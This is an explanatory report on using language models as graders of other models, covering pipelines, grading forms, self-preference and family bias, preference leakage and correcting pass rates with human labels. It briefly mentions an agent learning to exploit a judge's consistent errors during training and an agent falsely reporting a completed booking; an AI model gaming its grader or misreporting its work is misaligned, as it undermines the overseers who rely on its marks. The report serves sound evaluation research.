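# Using different AI models as agent and as judge: model pools and the choice of provider

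## What agents, judges and model pools are

Many AI systems use large language models both to do work and to grade it. The model that answers questions or carries out tasks is the agent, and the model that grades the result is the judge, which software manuals also call a grader, scorer or evaluator. One model can do both jobs, and in some tools it does so unless the user names another. Developers disagree about whether this is acceptable and how much they gain by using a judge from a different company.

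Teams use model judges because the alternatives have drawbacks. Code that compares text is fast and cheap, but it rejects correct answers that are worded unexpectedly. Human experts set the standard, but they are slow and expensive. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which trains the Claude models, describes model graders as a middle option. They can grade open-ended text and scale well, but their marks vary from run to run and need checking against human marks.

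### An example pipeline

Suppose a bank wants to know whether its support agent is ready for customers. It has 1,000 questions, most of them versions of "Where is my card?", and wants each answer marked pass or fail.

Software first sends each question to the agent. The agent usually calls the model several times per question, as it looks up the customer's record, queries the courier's tracking data and then writes a reply. If the test has no real customers, another model may have to play them. The software then sends each finished conversation to the judge along with the standard the answer has to meet, so checking one standard takes 1,000 judge calls. The judge returns a mark and usually a short reason. Ordinary code then counts the marks and gives the bank a pass rate.

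*Model Grading*, a manual page for the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) evaluation software, Inspect, describes a typical judge prompt. The prompt has four main parts: the question, the agent's answer, a criterion (for instance, that the answer should name Paris as the capital of France), and instructions to reason first and then give a grade, C for correct or I for incorrect. Code then extracts the letter from the reply. The judge gets only the original question and the answer from the conversation, unless the user asks to include all of it.

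A judge can only grade what is in its prompt. In an example from Anthropic, an agent may write that it has booked a flight when the airline's database contains no reservation. A judge that receives only the agent's final message can't catch this error, so evaluations of this kind often pair the judge with code that queries the database.

The marks then inform a decision, most obviously whether to release the agent. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Lima Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes a real version of the example at Nubank, a digital bank. Only agent versions whose marks hold steady or improve enter a live trial, and each trial of the card-delivery agent started with 1% of traffic. The ride-hailing company Lyft also ties its evaluations of support agents to launch decisions, according to *Build Evals That Actually Matter* (Ung and Sharma, 2026).

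Marks can also be used to rank models. In *LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark of open-ended legal tasks, the model Qwen3.6-27B grades 18 models, including some from Qwen. Qwen3.6-Max-Preview scored 51.30, and Kimi K2.6, from another company, scored 48.91. Because a judge may favor models from its own family, *LexRubric* checks the ranking against three legal experts and against judge models from three other companies, and reports high agreement with both.

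Finally, marks can become training data, either as rewards or as a filter that keeps the passing answers. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) covers this use on tasks where no program can check the answer.

Judge errors affect these uses differently. A judge that is equally lenient with every model inflates pass rates and may pass a bad agent, but it can still rank the models correctly. Leniency toward only one model distorts the ranking. In training, the agent can learn to exploit any consistent error the judge makes.

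### Three forms of grading

The bank's judge scores one answer without comparing it to another, which researchers call pointwise grading. The simplest scale is pass or fail. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a sample prompt in which the judge writes out its reasoning, then scores the answer from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity.

In pairwise grading, the judge gets two answers to the same question and picks the better one. If the bank wanted to compare an old version of its agent with a new one, it would collect 2,000 answers and make 1,000 comparisons. The result is a win rate, which doesn't show whether either version is good enough to release. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) makes a similar distinction, describing pairwise grading as central to collecting preferences and pointwise grading as most important where someone needs an absolute mark.

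The third form is a rubric, which breaks the standard into a list of yes-or-no criteria. For a support agent handling a refund, Anthropic suggests checking whether the agent showed empathy, explained the resolution clearly, and based its reply on the policy it had looked up. Anthropic also advises a separate judge call for each dimension of quality, so with three criteria the bank would need 3,000 judge calls instead of 1,000. hamel.dev's *AI Evals*, a question-and-answer guide that grew out of a course for engineers and product managers, recommends yes-or-no marks over a scale of 1 to 5 because human markers disagree about the gap between a 3 and a 4 and tend to pick middle scores to avoid hard decisions. A team that wants finer detail can check for five expected facts separately and report that four were present.

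The word "rubric" is also used more widely, to include scoring guides that give the judge a list of score options. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) found in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* that models tend to prefer options at particular positions in the list. Yes-or-no items leave less room for this preference, though they don't rule it out.

Any of these forms can include a reference answer, which is an example of a correct response. In *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, the judge receives the task, a reference solution and a candidate solution. It scores the candidate solution on up to ten dimensions and is not told who wrote it.

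### Ground truth and human labels

Ground truth is the correct mark for each item, which a judge's marks should match. Some tasks come with ground truth and need no judge. In an example from Anthropic's *Define success criteria and build evaluations*, people have labelled 1,000 tweets as positive, negative, neutral or mixed. The model names the sentiment of each tweet, and a line of code compares its answer with the label. A reply to an upset customer has no single correct wording, so people label a sample of replies by hand, and the team checks the judge against those labels before using it on the rest.

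At Nubank, three operations analysts labelled each conversation and the majority decided. One of the judges there checks whether the agent collected a usable delivery address before reissuing a card. With a first prompt of about 12 lines, the judge matched the analysts in 68.88% of cases, which is worse than giving every conversation the more common label (77.78%). A rewritten prompt of about 80 lines spelled out what a complete address contains and exempted conversations in which no card had to be posted, and agreement rose to 88.89%. The sample was only about 27 conversations (30% of the 90 labelled), so the gain over always giving the more common label is roughly three conversations. Larger samples for other criteria also showed gains.

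Teams sometimes compare judges with one another as well. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by luck:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which two markers agree and p_e the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. With the rewritten prompt for another criterion, Gupta and colleagues measured a kappa of 0.950 between GPT-5 and o3. They present such figures as evidence that scores are stable across vendors, but all seven judges they list are OpenAI models. Two models from one company can agree because both are right or because both are wrong about the same conversations, and kappa can be high in either case. Comparing the judges' scores with human labels can distinguish the two cases. On that same criterion, GPT-4.1-mini, the judge Nubank had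 tuned, matched the analysts 82% of the time.

### Provider, family and host

"Provider" has at least two meanings in the software, and confusing them leads to bad decisions about judges. In this report, it means the company that trained a model, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A family is a set of models that one provider developed from a shared line, such as the Claude models or the Qwen models. A host is the service that runs a model and answers requests to it.

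UK AISI's *Model Providers*, another page of the Inspect manual, lists companies that train models and cloud services that merely run them under the one heading of providers. The names that Inspect users type keep the two apart, however:

| Start of the model's name | Provider | Host |
|---|---|---|
| anthropic/ | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| anthropic/bedrock/ | Anthropic | Amazon |
| anthropic/vertex/ | Anthropic | Google |
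| anthropic/azure/ | Anthropic | Microsoft |
| openai/bedrock/ | OpenAI | Amazon |

The same Claude model reached through two hosts is still one judge. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a policy of strict equivalence across the hardware that runs Claude, whether customers reach it through Anthropic's own service, Amazon or Google. Some features differ between hosts. For example, when Claude's safety classifiers decline a request, Anthropic's own service can pass it to another Claude model, which the other hosts don't support. But the trained model is the same everywhere, so it has the same blind spots. If the bank runs its Claude judge through Amazon and then again through Google, it gains protection against an outage, but it pays for a second run without getting an independent second opinion.

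Two models from one family are a less clear case. Anthropic's *強力な実証的評価を作成する*, a Japanese version of its guide to building evaluations, calls it generally best practice to grade with a different model from the one that wrote the answer. The sample code uses Claude Opus 4 to answer and Claude Sonnet 4 to grade. This follows the advice as written, though both models come from the same provider.

A model pool is the list of models a system may call, with rules for which model may fill which role. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, describes an example from its own evaluation service in *Evaluate model performance using another LLM as a judge*. The service requires an agent (a "generator") and a judge (an "evaluator") and has a separate list of models for each. The judges come from Amazon, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Mistral, all through one host. A customer's own modified model may serve as the agent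 but is not on the list of judges. The lists don't require the agent and judge to come from different providers.

A pool may also have a fallback, a rule that sends a request to another model when the chosen one is missing or fails. If the bank's judge goes down after 600 answers and a fallback model grades the other 400, the pass rate mixes two standards.

### Reasons for splitting the roles

One reason to use a separate judge is that a judge may rate its own output above equally good output from another model (self-preference), or do the same for output from its model family (family preference). Another is that a judge may miss errors it would have made itself. A third is that an agent trained on text the judge wrote may score higher because its output resembles the judge's, a bias called preference leakage.

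The practical reasons for using different models are cost, skill at grading, and outages. A small model may grade well enough at a lower price, and a second model can stand in when the first is down. *PLawBench* (2026), a benchmark of legal practice, chose its judge for skill. It compared the grades given by Gemini-3.0-Pro-Preview, GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max with those of three legal experts, and chose Gemini because it agreed with the experts most closely.

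People often confuse favouritism with shared mistakes, but the two have different remedies. Suppose the bank promises a replacement card within ten working days, and the agent keeps counting ten calendar days. Of its 1,000 answers, 100 are wrong, 60 of them for this reason. The judge counts the same way, so it passes those 60 and fails the other 40. The bank sees a pass rate of 96%, but only 90% of the answers are correct. Suppose the judge would also get 100 wrong if it answered the questions itself. If its errors were independent of the agent's, both models would be wrong on about 10 questions (10% of 10% of 1,000). Here they are both wrong on at least 60, and researchers call this kind of overlap correlated errors.

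This judge would pass the same wrong date from any other company's agent, so the error is not bias towards one provider, and hiding the author's name would not correct it. Supplying the missing information would help: the rule about working days in the judge's prompt, a reference answer, a line of code that computes the date, or human labels that expose the gap. Microsoft (2026) warns its developers about a similar failure, in which a judge unfamiliar with a piece of software gives high scores to code that doesn't work, and recommends writing criteria so specific that the judge needs no expertise of its own.

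Favouritism produces a different pattern. A judge with the rule in its prompt might fail 90 of 100 wrong dates from another company's agent, but only 70 of 100 from an agent in its own model family. Adding more detail about working days to the prompt may not help much. Using a judge unrelated to any of the agents being graded would remove the reason to suspect favouritism, provided it grades equally well. That change would fix a shared mistake only if the new judge doesn't make the same mistake. The bank couldn't tell which problem it had from one agent's marks, because in both cases the judge passes wrong answers. It would need to compare the judge's marks on similar wrong answers from several models.

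Developers and researchers have drawn three conclusions from this. Some take the judge from a different provider than the agent. Others think the same model can usually serve as both agent and judge, as long as its grades agree with human labels, a view published on hamel.dev. Still others have judges from several providers grade each answer, then combine the grades.

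## The case for taking the judge from another provider

The argument for using a judge from another provider starts from the ordinary conflict-of-interest rule that whoever grades a piece of work should have no stake in its author. A model has no career or reputation to protect, so here a judge has a stake if it scores equally good answers differently depending on which model wrote them. If a Claude judge is generous to Claude answers in general, and not only to its own, then replacing it with another Claude model leaves the conflict in place, and the team needs a judge from another company.

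Using a judge from another provider also reduces the work of checking for bias. Suppose the bank can choose between two judges that agree equally well with human experts on a mixed sample of answers, and only one comes from the agent's provider. That judge may be inflating the agent's marks, and the overall agreement figure could hide this because it averages over many models. To find out, the bank would need human labels for each model separately. With the other provider's judge, it could skip most of this labelling.

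All of this assumes that the unrelated judge grades equally well, and it concerns favouritism, not shared mistakes.

### Recognition and preference in early models

By 2023 researchers had noticed that GPT-4 favoured its own answers in dialogue tests, although those answers may have been better. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) examined whether the preference was linked to models recognising their own text. The models it tested (GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2) are now outdated, but its design shaped most of the later work.

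The researchers took 1,000 news articles from each of two collections, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail, which come with summaries written by people. Each model summarised every article. Each model then judged pairs of unlabelled summaries of the same article, one of them its own, and picked the better one. A separate prompt asked which of the two it had written. The researchers asked every question twice, with the order of the summaries swapped, because the order often affected the answer. Llama 2 reversed its choice of the better summary 89% of the time when the order changed, and even GPT-4 did so 25% of the time.

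GPT-4 picked out its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The judges also favoured their own summaries more than differences in quality could justify. If two models agreed about which summaries were better, the rates at which each chose its own would add up to 100%. The actual rates added up to more than 100%, so on some articles each model chose its own summary over the other's, and at least one of them was wrong.

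The team then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 500 articles to identify their own summaries, and accuracy rose above 90%. The training didn't reward the models for preferring those summaries, but their self-preference rose roughly linearly with their ability to recognise them. Training on one collection also carried over to the other. The team also trained control versions on unrelated tasks, such as picking the longer summary or the one with more vowels. Their results fell on the same line, which makes it less likely that some side effect of fine-tuning produced the pattern.

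In a last experiment, each summary shown to the judges had a label naming its writer, and some labels were false. On XSUM, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched their preference to whichever summary was labeled as their own. On CNN/DailyMail the labels made no clear difference, and they had no effect on Llama 2 on either dataset.

Panickssery and colleagues call this evidence for a causal link, not proof. They also had no human ratings of the summaries, so they couldn't measure how much of the preference was undeserved.

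### Favouritism within a family

Measuring undeserved preference takes an outside standard of quality. It also takes some way to separate a judge that favours its relatives from one that is lenient with everybody. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, built both into one statistical model. Nine models from the GPT, Claude, Llama and Mistral families answered 596 prompts, which gave 5,364 answers. Three trained human raters scored each answer on six dimensions, such as completeness and faithfulness, and the same nine models scored them too. The team then fitted this regression:

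judge's score = α + δ + β × (human score) + γ × (own) + λ × (relative) + η + error

"Own" is 1 if the judge wrote the answer and 0 otherwise, and "relative" is 1 if another model from the judge's family wrote it and 0 otherwise. The term α is a constant, δ accounts for a judge's general severity or leniency, β measures how closely its scores follow the human ones, and η accounts for differences between the six dimensions. Self-preference is measured by γ and family preference by λ. In the paper's example, β is 0.8 and γ is 0.25. If humans score two answers at 0.5, the judge gives 0.4 to the one written by another model and 0.65 to its own.

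The GPT judges and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers. Claude 2 and Claude 3 Sonnet barely did, and Llama 3 8B scored its own answers lower. Preference for models of the same family was more consistent within each company. GPT and Claude judges gave higher scores to other models in their family, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. The effects were small, around 0.02, with average scores mostly between 0.90 and 1.00. But GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were only about 0.02 apart, so a bias of that size could decide which of them came first.

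These estimates held up under several checks, including a control for answer length and the removal of the two weakest models. They still depend on the human raters, whose agreement beyond chance was modest. And if a judge gives higher scores to a style that the raters don't care about, and also writes in that style, the difference shows up in the regression as self-preference. All nine models date from before 2025.

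*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) provides the best evidence on newer models. It tests 12 judges from five families, all released in 2025, on yes-or-no criteria. Two of its three benchmarks need no human opinion because a program can check whether an answer meets a criterion. IFEval has instructions such as "no commas", and LiveCodeBench has programming problems with hidden tests. The judge reads the answer and one criterion and decides whether the answer meets it, and the paper compares that decision with the program's result.

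Their measure looks only at criteria that an answer failed. It takes the share of these that the judge wrongly marks as met, and divides the judge's rate for its own answers by its average rate for unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means equal treatment, however lenient the judge is overall. A second ratio does the same for the judge's relatives. On LiveCodeBench, the rates behind the ratios look like this (the column for relatives multiplies the published ratio by the rate for unrelated models):

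| Judge | Failed tests marked as passed: own code | Code from relatives | Code from unrelated models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 22% | 1.9% |
| gpt-oss-120B (OpenAI) | 19.9% | 30% | 3.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% | 27% | 16.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8% | 69% | 57.9% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 6.3% | 9% | 7.6% |

As a judge, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to excuse a failure in its own code as in code from unrelated models, and about 12 times as likely to excuse one by its relative, gpt-oss-120B. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the ratios were 1.8 and 1.6. The ratio of 20 overstates GPT-5's favouritism, because GPT-5 failed only 337 tests and a strong model's failures are harder to spot. On tests that both GPT-5 and one rival had failed, the ratio dropped to 5.5 against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 12.3 against Qwen 3 235B. On IFEval, most ratios were only slightly above 1, and only two judges'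 ratios for their own answers were statistically distinguishable from 1.

The table also shows why the judge's skill matters. Llama 4 Maverick is from a different model family than GPT-5, but it approves more than half of all failing code from unrelated models. A team that replaced a GPT-5 judge with Llama 4 Maverick to gain independence would probably miss more of GPT-5's errors than before. Claude Sonnet 4.5 would be a more plausible replacement, although it would probably approve GPT-5's subtle failures at a higher rate than its 16.6% average.

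The third benchmark, HealthBench, covers medical conversations and includes subjective criteria, such as tone, that a program can't check. Pombal and colleagues therefore used the majority vote of five judges, one from each family, as the reference. GPT-5 wrongly marked its own failures as passes 1.5 times as often as those of unrelated models, and did so 1.4 times as often for another model in its family. Both ratios were slightly below 1 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and about 0.7 for Llama 4 Maverick. So not every company's models favor their own family on every task.

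On final HealthBench scores, taking the judge from the other provider would have reduced the inflation for GPT-5 but not for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Measured against its own average leniency, GPT-5 added 4.6 points out of 100 to its own score. Claude Sonnet 4.5 added only 1.9 points to GPT-5's score, so changing provider would have removed more than half of the inflation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 added 1.5 points to its own score, while GPT-5 added 2.0 points to it. GPT-5 marked gpt-oss-120B, also an OpenAI model, down by 1.5 points, despite more often passing it on criteria it had failed. This is possible because a total score also depends on the criteria a judge wrongly marks as failed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was one of the five reference judges and GPT-5 was not, which may make Claude's figures look better than they should.

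Extra reasoning doesn't seem to remove a judge's bias toward its own answers, though the margins of error are wide. On IFEval, Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded more accurately when it reasoned before answering (92% of verdicts correct, up from 84%), but its ratio for its own answers rose from 0.98 to about 1.6. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 1.5 and 1.7 at every setting.

### Why a judge would favour familiar text

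Researchers have proposed two mechanisms for this bias, one of which is that the judge recognizes its own writing. A model's answers have habitual phrasing and structure, and the judge gives a higher grade when it notices that these match its own. On this account, the bias should follow whatever the judge takes to be its own work, as it did when Panickssery and colleagues swapped the labels on XSUM. The bias should also weaken when the text is disguised.

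The other mechanism needs no recognition at all. A language model works by assigning a probability to each possible next word. Perplexity measures how surprising it finds a whole text of N words:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p(word | earlier words))

A model builds its answers largely from words to which it assigns high probability, so those answers tend to have low perplexity for that model. If a judge gives higher grades to text with low perplexity, it will favor its own answers. It will also favor any other text with low perplexity, which is most likely to come from related models trained on similar data.

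In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) argued that perplexity explains the bias, but they tested models that are now outdated. They used pairs of chatbot answers that people had already voted on. GPT-4 as judge agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own answer to another model's, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other answer, a gap of 52 percentage points.

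To look for the cause, they sorted pairs by the difference in perplexity between the two answers and compared the judge's choices with the human ones at each level. Four of the six models they could test favoured the more predictable answer more strongly than people did. They then compared pairs that included the judge's own answer with pairs that didn't. For most of the models, authorship made little difference once perplexity was equal. They couldn't run this analysis on GPT-4, which had the largest bias, because OpenAI didn't expose the necessary probabilities.

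Pombal and colleagues tested both mechanisms on the nine judges in their study whose weights are public. They asked each judge whether it had written a given answer, then separated its own answers into those it claimed and those it didn't. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 1.88 for the claimed answers and 0.72 for the others. The gap on HealthBench was smaller but in the same direction. When they compared only the most predictable answers, whoever had written them, the ratio was still 1.48 on LiveCodeBench and 1.03 on HealthBench, although it fell below 1 on IFEval. So predictability doesn't seem to explain everything. Recognition looks like the better explanation on code, although a judge may claim an answer because it looks good, in which case the claim results from the preference rather than causing it.

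*Beyond the Surface* (2025) adds that models already show the bias after pre-training, before any company has tuned them to behave as assistants. It also finds that part of what looks like self-preference occurs because the model's own answers are better.

The right remedy depends on which mechanism dominates. Paraphrasing the answers might be enough if judges respond to recognised authorship. If they respond to predictability instead, removing names has no effect, and a team needs a judge for which the agent's text is no more predictable than other text. A model from another company is a reasonable candidate, unless that company's training data came from the same source.

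### Preference leakage

Companies often train one model, the student, on text written by another, the teacher, because such text is cheap and good. If the teacher or a related model is then the judge, it can favour the student, a bias called preference leakage.

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, distinguish three ways in which the judge and the teacher can be related:

- They are the same model.
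- One inherits from the other, because a developer fine-tuned it from the other model or trained it on the other's output.
- They belong to the same family, and so share a design and much of their training data.

In the main experiment, three teacher models (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B) answered the same 30,000 prompts. The team then trained two small models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, separately on each teacher's answers. They used versions that had not yet been instruction-tuned, to keep out other influences. This produced three students from each small model, identical except for the teacher. The teachers then judged pairs of students on two benchmarks of open-ended questions.

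The leakage score compares how a student fares with its own teacher and with the rival's teacher. For each student it takes:

excess = (win rate from its own teacher − average of the two win rates) / average of the two win rates

The score is the mean excess of the two students. With GPT-4o and Gemini as teachers, it was 23.6% for the Mistral students and 27.9% for the Qwen students. If two students are equally good, a score of 23.6% means that each wins about 62 of 100 comparisons when its own teacher judges and 38 when the other teacher does. The corresponding scores were 16.4% and 21.9% with Llama and Gemini as teachers, and −0.1% and 1.7% with GPT-4o and Llama. The score only detects differences between two judges, so the near-zero scores could also mean that GPT-4o and Llama prefer much the same style and favour each other's students.

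With the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, Li and colleagues then varied how closely the judge was related to the teacher:

| Relation between judge and teacher | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Teacher had itself learned from the judge, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Teacher had itself learned from the judge, new prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series (for example GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo) | 8.9% |
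| Same family, older series (for example GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 2.8% |

The inheritance rows are the most worrying for anyone choosing a judge. Nearly all of the bias remained even though the student never saw the judge's writing and learned instead from a model that had learned from the judge.

Mixing the teacher's text with other data reduced the bias in proportion, but there was no threshold below which the bias vanished. The score also fell, to 5.2%, when the teacher was used only to choose the better of two answers and the student was trained on those choices.

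Recognition can't easily explain these results. The judges did little or no better than chance when asked to identify their own students' answers. Yet a small text classifier told the three kinds of student apart 82% of the time, so the teachers had influenced their students' writing in detectable ways. When another model rewrote the answers to remove stylistic features but keep the content, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini dropped from 17.5% to 9.0%. The judges seem to reward a style of writing without identifying whose it is, which is closer to what Wataoka and colleagues proposed.

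All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and the students learned almost entirely from one teacher's text, whereas most commercial training draws on a wider mix of sources. There is little evidence from actual leaderboards. On one that used GPT-4 as judge, three Vicuna models, which Li and colleagues count as students of GPT-4, ranked an average of 1.33 places higher than on a leaderboard based on human votes.

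### Relatives at other companies

In the main experiment, the judges came from OpenAI, Google and Meta, and the students they graded were small models from Mistral and Alibaba. A rule that the judge must come from another provider would have allowed every pairing, including those with the largest bias. The rule can also be stricter than necessary. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o share a provider, but the pairing that included them produced very little leakage.

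The provider's name is only a proxy for whether the agent's text derives from the judge's. Outsiders can rarely check this, because most developers don't disclose their training data. Pombal and colleagues suspect that most models are related to some degree, through training on each other's output or on similar data, and they consider how to measure relatedness an open question. If they are right, taking the judge from another provider makes a close relationship less likely but doesn't rule it out.

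The bank does know the part of the agent's training history that it added itself. If it fine-tunes an open Qwen model on 30,000 replies that a GPT model wrote, it should count the agent as a member of both families and choose a judge from outside them.

### Changing the prompt instead of the judge

An alternative is to keep the same judge and change how it grades. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* that a judge giving one overall verdict has to weigh too much at once and can take shortcuts, such as favouring its own style. Their prompt makes the judge compare two answers on one dimension at a time. It requires no retraining, human labels or second provider.

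The team needed pairs of equally good answers to measure the effect. Twenty models answered 100 questions, and two benchmark judges, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer from 0 to 10 on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. The team treated answers within 0.25 points of each other as equal. They dropped any judge that picked the better answer less than 80% of the time when the scores differed by 2.5 points or more, since a judge that guesses would look unbiased. For each remaining judge, they counted how often it picked its own answer from an equal pair and subtracted a baseline measured on pairs that didn't include its answers.

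Capable models were often no fairer than weak ones, and sometimes less fair. The structured prompt reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average. A judge that had picked its own answer 10 percentage points too often would now do so about 7 points too often.

Changing the wording helps, but more than two thirds of the bias remains. The measurement also relies on two models to define equal quality, and they may have family preferences of their own. Human experts who sorted a deliberately difficult sample of answers by quality agreed with the automatic classification of pairs 79.8% of the time. Pombal and colleagues' results suggest a limit to breaking a judgement into small parts. Yes-or-no criteria already do this, and on IFEval they produced much less self-preference than pairwise comparison. But asking about one criterion at a time gave slightly more bias than presenting the whole list.

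A team can use both an unrelated judge and a structured prompt. The prompt alone is weaker protection than an unrelated judge when the agent belongs to the judge's model family or was trained on the judge's outputs. Yang and colleagues measured how judges score their own answers, and the prompt may not reduce favouritism towards these other models by the same amount.

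## The case for using the same model and checking it against human labels

Hamel Husain, the engineer behind hamel.dev, argued in October 2025 that a team can usually use one model as both agent and judge. He accepts that models can favour their own output, but says that judging is a different task from producing the output and that the judge's agreement with human labels is what ultimately matters.

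The advice assumes a judge that answers a narrow pass-or-fail question. The bank's agent has to look up a customer's record, make sense of the courier's data and write a polite reply, while the judge might only check whether the reply gives the delivery date in the record. Husain reports that repeated rounds of comparison with human labels usually bring such a judge into agreement with them. He suggests starting with the most capable model available and looking for a cheaper one later. If the judge still disagrees with people, he would try another model, but he doesn't recommend this by default because adding a provider can take real effort in some organisations.

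Husain gives no figures, so his advice is best read as a practitioner's experience. The point about different tasks is also weaker than it sounds, because a model that miscounts working days when it writes a reply will probably miscount them when it checks one. The case for using the same model therefore depends mostly on the human labels, which can expose both this error and favouritism.

### True positive and true negative rates

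Husain recommends measuring two rates on a held-out set of labelled answers, meaning answers the team didn't use while writing the judge's prompt. Without a held-out set, a team could keep revising the prompt until it fits the quirks of 50 familiar conversations but fails on new ones.

- The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of answers passed by people that the judge also passes.
- The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of answers failed by people that the judge also fails.

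A judge can have a high overall agreement rate with people and still be useless. If 90% of the bank's answers are good, a judge that passes everything agrees with people 90% of the time but catches none of the bad answers, so its TPR is 1 and its TNR is 0.

### Correcting a pass rate

The same two rates let a team correct the pass rate that the judge reports. The judge passes most of the good answers and, by mistake, some of the bad ones:

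observed rate = true rate × TPR + (1 − true rate) × (1 − TNR)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1)

Suppose the judge passes 80% of the bank's 1,000 answers, with a TPR of 0.95 and a TNR of 0.70. The corrected rate is 0.50 / 0.65, or about 77%. The counts agree, since the judge would pass about 731 of 770 good answers and 69 of 230 bad ones, for a total of 800.

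The correction doesn't depend on why the judge makes mistakes. In the earlier working-days example, where the bank saw a pass rate of 96%, human labels would show a TPR of 1 and a TNR of 0.40. The formula gives 0.36 / 0.40, or 90%, which is the true pass rate.

However, the formula corrects only the average. The bank would know that about 60 of the 960 passed answers are wrong, but not which ones. That may be enough for a release decision, but it doesn't help much if the bank wants to train a new agent on the passed answers, because the wrong ones are still among them.

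### Why each pair needs its own labels

The correction goes wrong if the two rates come from a different agent's answers. Suppose the bank measured the TNR of 0.70 on an agent from another company, then switched to an agent from the judge's own family. The judge passes more of the new agent's bad answers, so its TNR is only 0.60. The judge again reports an 80% pass rate, which the bank corrects to 77% using the old labels. The right figure is 0.40 / 0.55, or about 73%. If the bank were choosing between the two agents by their uncorrected pass rates, it would see a tie at 80% and miss a difference of four percentage points.

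The gap can be wider than this. In the coding results from Pombal and colleagues, GPT-5 wrongly passed 1.9% of the tests that unrelated models' code had failed and 38.0% of those its own code had failed, which correspond to TNRs of 0.98 and 0.62. With an observed rate of 80% and a TPR of 0.95, the corrected rates are 84% and 74%. Favouritism may not explain the whole gap, but the bank would need to use the lower TNR for its correction either way.

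So a team needs human labels for each pair of agent and judge, and should check the pair again when either model changes. This applies even when the judge comes from another provider, because one agent's errors may still be harder for it to catch than another's.

Labelling can get expensive because only failed answers help estimate the TNR. If the bank labels 100 answers at random and 23 of them are bad, its TNR estimate of 0.70 has a margin of error of about 0.19. Allowing for the uncertainty in all three inputs, the corrected pass rate is accurate to within about 10 percentage points. The 100 labels alone, without the judge, would give the pass rate to within about 8 points.

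For a single batch, this correction gives the bank nothing it couldn't get from the labels. It helps when the bank reuses the two rates on later batches, which is safe only while the agent keeps making similar kinds of errors. More failed answers would reduce the margin on the TNR, to about 0.06 with 200 of them. The bank shouldn't use the judge's own marks to find these answers, because it would then miss the failures that the judge overlooks.

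### Studies that changed the judge

If changing the judge rarely makes a difference, the bank can worry less about which model it chooses. Several studies from 2026 compared judges from different companies and found small effects or none, though some of the studies were better able to detect favouritism than others.

The largest re-grading is in *User as Code* (Li, 2026), which compares ways for a personal assistant to remember facts about its user. Seven systems each answered 600 questions from the LOCOMO benchmark and 500 from LongMemEval. Gemini 3 Flash wrote all the answers and also graded them. The grading prompt included the correct answer and instructions to be generous about wording. Claude Opus 4.7 then graded all 7,700 answers again using the same prompt.

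Both judges ranked the seven systems in the same order on each benchmark. Cohen's kappa between the judges was 0.74 to 0.84 on LOCOMO, depending on the system, and 0.89 to 0.97 on LongMemEval. On LOCOMO, Claude gave every system a score 2 to 6 percentage points lower than Gemini did. The largest gap was for Mem0, which scored 29.3% with Gemini and 23.3% with Claude. The judges disagreed on about 60 of Mem0's 600 answers, and the gap implies that Gemini marked about 48 of those correct when Claude marked them wrong.

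This is good evidence that the comparison between memory systems doesn't depend on the judge. It is very little evidence about favouritism between model families, because every ranked system used Gemini to write its answers. If Gemini favoured its own writing, it could have raised all seven scores without changing their order. The drop under Claude might reflect such favouritism, or Claude may simply be a stricter grader. Li has no human labels for these answers that could distinguish between the two explanations.

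A better test needs agents from several families. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, used four models as agents. Each had to explain how 84 small neural networks worked, by describing what the individual components did and what task the whole network performed. The researchers knew the right explanations from the way the networks had been built. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both served as judges and compared each explanation with the reference:

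| What the judge scored | Judge | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen-3-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall task | GPT-5.4 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Overall task | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.29 |
| Components | GPT-5.4 | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| Components | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.27 |

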